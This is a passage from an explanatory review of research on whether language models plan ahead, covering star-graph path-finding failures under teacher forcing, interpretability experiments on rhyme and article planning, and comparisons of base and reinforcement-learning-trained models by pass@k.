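      12 -- 31 -- 44 -- 8
     /
    5 -- 40 -- 17 -- 63 -- 26
     \
      3 -- 22 -- 71 -- 9
```

The model doesn't see this picture. It gets a shuffled list of edges, each with the node nearer the centre first, followed by the start and the goal:

```
17 63 | 5 3 | 44 8 | 22 71 | 5 40 | 31 44 | 63 26 | 5 12 |
3 22 | 40 17 | 71 9 | 12 31 / 5 26 =
```

The answer is the path 5, 40, 17, 63, 26. It is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because the only edge into 26 comes from 63, the one into 63 from 17, and the one into 17 from 40. From the centre, though, three edges lead outwards, and each looks equally plausible as a first step. To write 40 first, the model has to trace the arm in its activations before it has written any of the path.

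In training, teacher forcing gives the model the correct path so far before each prediction, which makes most of the path trivial:

| Token to predict | Path the model sees | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | Tracing the arm back from 26 |
| 17 | 5, 40 | Finding the edge that starts with 40 |
| 63 | 5, 40, 17 | Finding the edge that starts with 17 |
| 26 | 5, 40, 17, 63 | Finding the edge that starts with 63 |

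Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut in the last three rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. The shortcut requires little more than an induction head. The model soon predicts the tokens in those rows correctly, and they then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so it can learn to trace an arm only from its errors on the first token.

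Learning from that token is hard because a partly correct method gets no credit. Suppose tracing the arm takes four operations and the model could learn any of ten candidates for each. Only one of the 10,000 combinations works, and a combination with three correct operations scores no better than one with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under assumptions like these, the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the number of operations.

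A model that has learned only the shortcut picks an arm at random and follows it correctly to the end. Its accuracy is $1/d$, or one third in this example.

The experiments matched this prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, from scratch, and fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 Large. Each model trained on up to 200,000 graphs of one size until it got all of them right, but its accuracy on new graphs of the same size was close to $1/d$. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that node's arm, whether or not it led to the goal. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports the same failure in ordinary models, which stayed at about 20% accuracy on stars with five arms.

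The models could do the task if they wrote the path backwards, because each token is a simple lookup when the path starts from the goal. Even the models trained from scratch learned to do this. So the failure came from what the models learned from forward paths, not from a limit of the architecture or the difficulty of the puzzle.

### Missing steps and shuffled edges

Removing the shortcut was not enough for a small transformer to learn to look ahead. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained the model to predict only the first node, which left no later node to copy. It still failed in all 11 training runs for each number of arms from two to five.

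This doesn't contradict Bachmann and Nagarajan, who report the same experiment in the final version of their paper. They argue that the later nodes could have shown the model how to trace the path, but the shortcut keeps the model from learning this from them. Removing those nodes from training loses the same information.

Frydenlund also found that the layout of the prompt matters. When he kept each arm's edges together and in order, and put the start and goal before the graph, the model learned the puzzle in every run. With the start and goal after the graph, it succeeded in every run with two arms but in only 9% of runs with five, probably because the attention mask prevents the vectors for the edges from depending on a goal that comes later. Moving the goal to the front didn't help when the edges were shuffled, so part of the difficulty is reassembling an arm from scattered edges, in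 addition to looking ahead.

### Training that looks further ahead

Most of the proposed remedies make the model predict more than one token from the same position. At node 5, it has to predict 40, 17 and 63 without being shown 40 first, so it can't follow the arm by using each node to look up the next. Bachmann and Nagarajan did this by replacing the visible answer with meaningless filler tokens during training. The model learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it found the backward route by itself.

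This worked only on some of the easier graphs, in 5 of the 15 experiments by Frydenlund's count. In most of the others, the models couldn't even fit the training data, because without the shortcut they had nothing easy to learn.

Multi-token prediction keeps the ordinary next-token training and adds outputs that predict tokens further ahead, but it isn't reliable on these graphs either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed with four extra outputs on a star with five arms and four nodes per arm. Only a model trained to predict the order in which upcoming tokens appear reached perfect test accuracy.

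Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a model to predict its own future activations. Let $h_t$ be the final-layer vector at position $t$. A small extra network receives $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$, and has to predict $h_{t+1}$. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next-token}}+\lambda_h\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next-}h}+\lambda_{KL}\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

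The second term measures the error in the predicted vector, and the third compares the token probabilities that the predicted and actual vectors produce. The two $\lambda$ values set the weights of these terms. This probably helps because the extra network can't read the prompt. At node 5 it receives the correct next node, 40, but can't look up the edge from 40 to 17. $h_t$ must therefore already contain the information that 17 follows 40, so the transformer has to work out more of the path in advance.

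This method solved close to 100% of puzzles on all three star sizes that Teoh and colleagues tried, the largest with seven arms of six nodes. The other methods, including multi-token prediction, all failed on at least one size. The advantage was smaller in Countdown, a game that asks for a target number made from a few given numbers:

| Training method | Countdown puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Next token only | 33.1% |
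| Multi-token prediction, 1 step ahead | 39.2% |
| Multi-token prediction, 8 steps ahead | 57.3% |
| Next-latent prediction, 1 step ahead | 54.8% |
| Next-latent prediction, 8 steps ahead | 58.7% |

Both methods leave the model's work at test time unchanged. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) also adds computation at test time. At a chosen position, the model feeds its final vector back into its context as if it were another token, and repeats this for $\tau$ steps before writing the next token. Training compares these vectors with the next $\tau$ correct tokens. The vectors can attend to each other in both directions, so what the model computes for the fifth token can change its prediction for the first.

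The tests on other planning tasks used two-layer transformers trained from scratch. The "pause tokens" method adds the same number of blank tokens, which give the model room for extra computation but don't train it to look ahead.

| Training method | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | Paths in a graph | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 78.0% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 18.5% |
| Pause tokens | 86.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 19.5% |
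| Latent lookahead | 93.5% | 35.5% | 91.8% | 21.5% |

The result on full-size Sudoku is the most convincing, because blank tokens didn't help there at all. The improvement on mazes could be chance, since the test set had only about 200 mazes. Extra layers didn't make up for the lack of lookahead, as a 32-layer model trained in the ordinary way solved only 80% of the small Sudokus.

The benefits have been hard to reproduce in language models. When Noci and colleagues added lookahead to two pretrained models with up to a billion parameters, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed, and the models struggled to learn the new behaviour. Teoh and colleagues pretrained models with 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary text. Their method averaged at best 59.2% on standard tests, compared with 58.8% for next-token training, and made next-token predictions slightly worse. Larger models might benefit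 more, or these tests may require little looking ahead. But the results don't suggest that the star-graph failure is a major handicap on ordinary text.

### The same puzzle in a prompt

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends beyond graphs. A novelist, for example, may have to invent a backstory before writing the opening conflict, because the ending depends on that backstory. They conjecture that a model trained on many novels would learn to continue from whatever has already happened, but not to set up an ending in advance. They haven't tested this, and unlike with star graphs, a partly suitable opening to a story is still better than a random one, so training can reward partial progress.

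The length of the arms also matters. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained models to name the correct first node on stars of a single size. A small transformer could learn this with three nodes per arm but not with four. This is consistent with earlier results, where the smallest graphs that models failed on had four nodes per arm. In the successful models, attention mostly moved backwards from the goal to the centre, at least when there were three or more arms.

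They then tried the puzzle on large pretrained models. All had to answer without writing any reasoning, except in the last row:

| Model | How it learned the task | Longest arm above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Training from scratch | 3 nodes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 nodes |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 nodes |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Instructions in the prompt | 5 nodes |
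| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Demonstrations in the prompt | 7 nodes |
| Models that write out the path | Training on written steps | 20 nodes, the longest tried |

GPT-5.4 did better with frozen weights and a few demonstrations than any model that Xu and colleagues trained directly on arms of a given length. The original failure therefore doesn't set a limit on what a large model can do from a prompt. The standard for success is low, though. A model passes at a given length if it does reliably better than guessing for at least one number of arms, so it may still get many puzzles wrong. GPT-5.4 is also a post-trained model, not a base model.

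The method seems harder to learn than to use. Models fine-tuned only on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing, but some models fine-tuned on shorter arms could handle up to eight nodes. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of short and long problems, looked at least 15 steps ahead. A model can learn the first few operations from short problems and then only has to repeat them on longer ones. Ordinary text presumably also contains problems of many lengths, which may be one reason pretrained models do better than the original experiments suggest.

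Models still seem limited in how far they can trace an arm in one prediction. When Xu and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models arms that were too long, many of the wrong answers were nodes further along the correct arm. These made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model had apparently traced the right path back from the goal but stopped before it reached the centre.

Writing the steps down removes most of the difficulty. In the example above, a model that first writes "26, 63, 17, 40" needs only one lookup per token and can then give the path in the right order. This is the same as the reversed training that worked from the start, except that the model reverses the path in its chain of thought. Models trained to do this learned to solve stars with 20 nodes per arm in only 20 training updates. Gemini 3 Pro could also use written reasoning when it solved Blocksworld problems presented as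 star-shaped graphs, although moving blocks is a different task from finding a path.

The star-graph results therefore show a weakness in one kind of training, on forward paths of a fixed length with no intermediate steps before the first choice. They can't show whether a pretrained model plans ahead in its activations when it writes ordinary text. Testing that requires experiments that change those activations and observe what the model writes.

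## Rhymes and articles: looking for a plan inside the model

Rhyming verse is useful for testing whether a model plans ahead. The second line of a couplet has to make sense and end in a rhyme, and a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that nothing fits. Researchers also know where the rhyme will appear, so they can change an activation earlier and check the last word. Anthropic published the best-known experiment in 2025. Later studies of open models have confirmed some of its findings, but their results differ on whether models usually shape a line to lead up to its rhyme.

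### A carrot and a rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers had expected improvisation. On that account, the model would write most of the line without a goal, and at the last word the need for a rhyme and the mention of a carrot would together favour "rabbit". To check, they had to turn the model's activations into something readable, which is hard because a single number in an activation vector usually plays a part in many unrelated computations. They trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward networks with a much larger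 set of units, called features. In its simplest form, a transcoder computes

$$z=f(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{y}=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters a feed-forward network, $z$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the network's output. The matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ are learned, and $f$ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training keeps nearly all entries of $z$ at zero for any given input, and many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or sound.

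Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and checking which tokens it makes more probable. They then test the label by changing the feature's activation from $z$ to $z'$, adding $W_{dec}(z'-z)$ to the real model's activations and letting the model continue. If a "rabbit" feature helps produce the word "rabbit", suppressing the feature should make the word less likely.

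Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The end of "grab it" had activated features for its sound, which had activated the features for these two candidates. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, "habit" became more likely as the last word. They could also inject a "green" feature from another poem and get a line ending in "green", although nothing in the prompt rhymes with it. The intervention worked only at the line break.

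Suppressing "rabbit" changed the rest of the line too. One of the new lines was "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison to a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" in the original to the "rabbit" features at the line break, which had activated features for comparisons. So the model had chosen a likely ending and then picked words that led to it.

They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the listed successes ends in "hare" instead, so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

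The 70% measures how well Haiku follows a plan inserted into its activations. It is less clear how often Haiku plans by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. Across all the prompts they tried, their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter, and they present the published cases as proof that a mechanism exists. The carrot poem is strong evidence that Haiku can plan a line of verse, but not that it usually does.

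### Forward and backward planning

A model's later output can be predictable even if the model has no plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, a co-author of the Haiku study, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe, a small model trained to read information out of another model's activations, could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model needs no goal to write them because each number follows from the ones before it. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

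Hanna and Ameisen therefore require two causal effects. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens, and its activations represent a later token or concept $t$.

- In forward planning, this representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k$ is greater than 1.
- In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context into which $t$ fits.

They count a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation could stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning. But "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was, so the representation probably doesn't influence that word. Pre-caching, where a model stores information for later tokens, can also happen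 without backward planning. The "rabbit" features in Haiku meet both conditions because they influenced "like" as well as "rabbit".

### An accountant needs "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is about the smallest possible case of backward planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has a basis for writing "an" only if it already predicts "accountant" as the noun. Hanna and Ameisen compiled 458 descriptions of professions and other nouns, 105 of which needed "an". They tested five post-trained Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and included one solved example in each prompt.

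All five models usually got "a" right. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some of the "an" cases right. Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right. Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the smaller models' errors. In a similar task, some could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the successful cases, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that favour "an". To test whether these features mattered, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in cases the model had got right, which lowered accuracy on "an". Multiplying them by five in cases the model had got wrong raised accuracy sharply, while boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. The interventions also worked on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which seem to have a less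 reliable version of the same mechanism.

Neither intervention had much effect on the "a" cases. "A" is far more common than "an" in English, so a model can write it by default, without using any information about the upcoming noun. The high scores on that half of the test are therefore no evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler explanation that the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the one for "an", so that boosting one word also boosts the other. They boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which leaves only the direct effect on the output. This hurt accuracy as often as it helped, so most of the benefit must pass through other features, including those for the article.

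One could also object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, like a word of two tokens. The researchers reply that the models also choose "is" correctly in "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and the number don't form a fixed phrase. This seems a good answer, but the plan is very short in both tasks, since the planned word comes one token after the word it affects.

### Qwen's couplets

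To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines of couplets, written by a larger Qwen model so that they wouldn't come from famous poems. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words with matching vowels, such as "craze" and "page", also counted.

The features suggest that the model produced the rhyme without planning the line. They showed little sign of a goal when the model began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and directed attention to the last word of the first line. This brought information about the word's sound into the second line, which made rhyming words more likely.

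Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for that line's rhyming sound and boosted those for a different one. In the larger models, about 40% of the second lines ended in the new rhyme, not far below the normal success rate of 60%. So these models did some forward planning, by Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

To test for backward planning, the researchers compared the steered lines with the original ones. If the model had built the steered lines towards the new rhyme, it should complete them with that rhyme more often than it does the original lines. The researchers removed the last word from both and had the model fill it in while they kept steering towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. Without steering, it completed the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.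 Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words didn't suit the new rhyme noticeably better.

This result depends on having found the right features. The researchers chose them with an automatic rule that they say misses many relevant ones, so they may have changed only part of a plan. They also found hints of shorter plans in the larger models. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in simple prose stories, the models sometimes used the word in a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, and the effect depended on the strength of the boost.

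### Twenty-three models and a different test

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion with a simpler method. To steer a model from rhyme $A$ to rhyme $B$, they averaged its activations over 85 first lines with each rhyme and took the difference:

$$s_{A\to B}=1.5\,(\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A)$$

$\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the averages at one layer and one position, such as the last word of the first line. They added this vector to the activations at that position and let the model write the second line as usual. This method needs no transcoder, so they could test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base versions of nearly all.

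Gemma 2 9B, for instance, followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering on the last word worked in every model. The new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering, except in the models that were worst at rhyming.

This result alone doesn't show that a model plans. The last word of the first line determines what the second line should rhyme with. If steering makes the activations at "brick" resemble those at "rain", a model that selects its rhyme only at the end of the second line will use the altered activations and rhyme with "rain", so the ending will change even without a plan.

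Their regeneration test is more informative. For example, Maar and colleagues took the generated line "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted the word "trick" and the first line of the couplet, then had the model finish the line. Without the first line, the model had nothing to rhyme with, so it could recover the rhyme only if the rest of the second line led towards it. All 23 models recovered the rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the original line towards a new rhyme, the models recovered the new rhyme at a similar rate.

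Steering could produce some of this effect by changing what the second line is about. Lines that rhyme with "rain" probably mention weather or pain more often than other lines, and the steering vector may include that difference. A second line about weather is then more likely to end in "rain", whether or not the model planned the word in advance. Averaging over 85 lines should reduce this problem, but it can't remove a difference shared by most lines with the same rhyme.

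Maar and colleagues also tested "a" and "an", using pairs of nouns such as "heart" and "eye". They steered the models at each question mark, and this changed the article as well as the noun in all 23 models. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as a billion parameters.

Maar and colleagues measured whether steering shifts the proportions of "a" and "an", which can happen even in a model that often chooses the wrong article. Their finding is therefore compatible with the Qwen-3 results, where only the largest of the five models was reliable. Their steering vector could also represent the article itself, since one set of questions leads to "an eye" and the other to "a heart". Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with the other features held fixed is better evidence that the noun influences the article.

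### A rhyme at the line break

The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own. Haiku's plans were found there, but Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, published in May 2026, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui examined the line break in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

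They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes that used activations at the first word of the second line. On ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the result on couplets wasn't just due to predictable text.

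Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They ran each model on two prompts that differed only in the rhyme, for example with "fright" or "fear" at the end of the first line. They copied activations from one run into the other at a single position, which researchers call activation patching, and counted how often the second line took the other rhyme:

| Model | Activations copied at the last word | Activations copied at the line break |
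|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

A probe could read the rhyme from activations at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing those activations had almost no effect on what the models wrote. Both models apparently continued to draw on the rhyming word itself. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, with the influence moving there from the last word at around layer 30 of 62, mostly through five attention heads.

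The study used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages may not hold for other poems. But the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is far too large to be chance, and steering vectors showed the same pattern for the three largest models. Ma and Rui measured only the last word of the line, so their experiment tests forward planning. The evidence that Gemma-3-27B also builds the line towards the rhyme comes from Maar and colleagues, whose regeneration test gave similar results whether they steered at the line break or at the last word.

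### The carrot again, and some Python

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the small model Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as part of a plan if it promotes a later word and suppressing it has three effects: the next token changes, at least one word in between changes, and the later word disappears from the output.

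No feature met these conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, where a match in sound combined with the sense of compulsion in "had to grab it". This closely resembles the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku. The two models produced equally good rhymes, so an observer couldn't have told from the couplets which model had planned.

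Nainani and colleagues also applied their method to 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the other 36 were inconclusive. In one problem, the program had to sort pairs by their second element. After the name of the list, the model wrote a comma, which left room for the sorting rule `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature that promotes "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and left out the rule.

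Another of their cases is less convincing. The program had to compute tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), and the formula contains a 2. The researchers traced the plan for this 2 back to a feature at the word "find" in the prompt. Judging by the prompt format, "find" comes before the words that say what to compute, so the model did not yet have the information that the task involved tetrahedral numbers. Suppressing the feature did change the program, but the feature can't have represented a plan for this particular formula. An early feature can affect a later word for reasons unrelated to a goal, so some of the 13 cases may not be planning.

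Gemma-2-2B's base version solved all 11 of the problems that the tuned version had solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned version had solved by planning. The researchers had chosen problems that the tuned model could solve, so the base model was bound to look worse overall. That selection doesn't explain why all six failures were in the planning group, though those problems may have been harder. Nainani and colleagues found the same kind of features in the base model, sometimes for the wrong word, and concluded that instruction tuning improves plans rather than creating them. Maar and colleagues could also steer rhymes in base models, usually with weaker effects. So next-token pretraining seems to be enough for at least some of the short-range planning that these tests detect.

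### Model, method or definition

The studies' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Each study either found that models can rhyme without much planning or found nothing that rules this out, and those that compared sizes found stronger signs of planning in larger models. Maar and colleagues' detailed analysis of Gemma 2 9B also fits the Qwen-3 results. Two of Gemma's attention heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affected the output mainly near the end of the second line. Even a model with rhyme information at the line break may therefore write much of the second line before the rhyme affects its output.

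Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between models. Ma and Rui used one method on all 14 models and got a completely different result for Gemma-3-27B than for the others. Size can't be the only reason, because Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger. The contrast between Haiku and Gemma-2-2B on the carrot line is probably also real, although the tools weren't equally sensitive. The Haiku transcoder had 30 million features, while the Gemma study used about 400,000, so the Gemma study was more likely to miss a plan.

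The dispute over backward planning is more about method. Both Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models, but only Maar and colleagues found that the rhyme influences the words leading up to it. They hid the first line, so their test could detect even a slight tendency towards the rhyme in the remaining words. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line visible, so the model could get the rhyme directly from that line or from the steering, and the words in between made little difference. Qwen-3 probably favours words that suit the rhyme slightly, but doesn't depend on them to finish the couplet.

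Whether this qualifies as planning then depends on the definition. If any shift above chance counts, even models with a billion parameters plan. If the line has to be noticeably better suited to the planned ending, Haiku's carrot poem qualifies and most of Qwen's couplets don't. The stricter standard seems more useful for multi-step tasks, where a slight preference for a suitable first step isn't enough if that step has to be right.

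### Guessing heights

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that plans become firmer as a model writes. Their starting point is that prompts written by people differ slightly from the text a model would produce itself. They describe the model's planned response $s$ to a prompt $I$ in a subject area $\phi$ as

$$P(s\mid I,\phi)\propto P(I\mid s,\phi)\,P(s\mid\phi)$$

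The first factor is how well the response accounts for the prompt, and the second is how common such responses are in that area generally. If the prompt is unfamiliar, many responses account for it about equally well, so the model defaults to common ones. As the model's own text fills the context, the first factor should matter more, and the plan should stop changing.

To test this, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to keep guessing the heights of random adults in the UK. Each model wrote 69 series of 60 guesses, with each series starting from a different height between 151 and 220 cm. The researchers then fitted a linear formula to predict a later guess from the activations at an earlier comma. For the third guess ahead, the share of variance the formula explained rose over the series to nearly 80% for Llama and almost 100% for Qwen.

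Repetition could produce the same rise in predictability. The models always chose the most probable token, so nothing random happened after the starting height, and language models often fall into loops when they write long lists this way. Suppose a series settles into 175, 168, 182, 175, 168, 182. The third guess ahead always matches the one the model has just written, so activations that record the current number would be enough to predict it perfectly. The guesses may have been related even though the instructions asked about randomly drawn people. Yan and colleagues report no check for loops, so we can't tell whether the series repeated.

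The researchers also report no test on held-out series. Each activation vector has 3,584 or 4,096 entries, and an unrestricted linear formula with that many inputs could almost always fit 69 numbers exactly, even if they were random. They used LASSO, a method that penalises large coefficients and sets many to zero. This limits overfitting, but only new series would show how well the formula predicts. Overfitting doesn't obviously explain why the fit improved over time, so possible repetition is the more serious weakness.

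In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and continued the list. They then did the same with the 64 numbers they had generated. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after the real sample and 9.4 after its own, as the theory predicts. But when the true mean was 30, the average moved away from it, from 29.4 to 33.7. For Qwen, none of the seven differences between the two conditions was statistically significant. Also, the experiment measures bias in the first number, and that bias could shrink without any change in how far ahead the model plans.

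Neither experiment intervened on the activations, so the height series could be another case of 0, 2, 4, 6. In a stronger test, researchers would add some randomness to the guesses, fit the formula on some starting heights, and test it on others. They would also check whether the activations predict later guesses better than the numbers already written do. If so, they could change the activations and see whether the later guesses also changed.

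### From a planned word to planned steps

Planning a rhyme takes very little reasoning, even though the rhyme is a distant goal. Haiku had to pick a word and then write phrases that led to it. It didn't have to track a changing situation, and most small mistakes mid-line would have been harmless.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which the model took more internal steps, but only to produce the next token, so it didn't need to plan ahead. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". Its activations contained features for Texas, which the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". To answer "Austin", the model had combined two facts within a single prediction, although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed.

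A latent plan for the kitchen with one mug would need both a distant goal and several steps. The activations would have to represent what each action does to the mug and the kettle, and the later need for clean water would have to change an earlier choice. None of these studies found such a plan in a language model, but Nainani and colleagues cite research on networks trained for chess and Sokoban, whose activations contained information about moves several steps ahead. Neural networks can evidently learn to represent such plans when the training requires it, although each of these networks learned only one game.

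## One base model before and after reasoning training

Reasoning models did far better than other models on large Blocksworld problems and on running sums of many numbers. To find out how much of this ability comes from pretraining, researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version on the same problems. They mostly use mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, the standard algorithm, then scores each solution against the others in its group:

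$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes solutions with positive scores more probable and the others less probable. If all eight solutions in a group are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

### A hundred attempts at each problem

A single attempt can't distinguish a problem that a model solves rarely from one that it never solves. Researchers use pass@k for this, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

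$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

At 2% per attempt, pass@100 is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. In practice, researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ attempts would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems, so which of two models scores higher can depend on $k$. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, while the model after reasoning training has a 90% chance on half the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 2%. Their scores are about equal at 35 attempts, and at 100 the base model leads by 87% to 50%.

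Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained further using only reinforcement learning. The six mathematics tests ranged from grade-school problems to AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

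Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training. These are its scores on 821 problems outside the training set:

| Training updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They concluded that the training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. The gain in reliability is better supported than the narrowing. In their comparison of six training algorithms, three of the resulting models matched or slightly outperformed the base model at 256 attempts on these problems, and all six slightly outperformed it on MATH500, an easier test. The narrowing seems to depend on the algorithm and the length of training.

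Newer models show a similar crossover. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested two Qwen3 models on 120 AIME problems:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
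| Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 50.1% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

The base models caught up between 128 and 256 attempts, though their leads at the end are too small to mean much.

Yue and colleagues went further and claimed that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already exist in the base models. Part of their evidence is that a base model assigns low perplexity to the trained model's solutions. They checked this on only two problems, and perplexity is based on the average log probability per token, which can hide a rare but decisive choice. If a 1,000-token solution contains one step that the base model would take once in a million attempts, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

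### Lucky answers

A model can also reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one with a probability of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. This left 18 of the 30 problems from 2024, and the curves looked much the same. Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the reasoning-trained model had at least one for 23 of 25.

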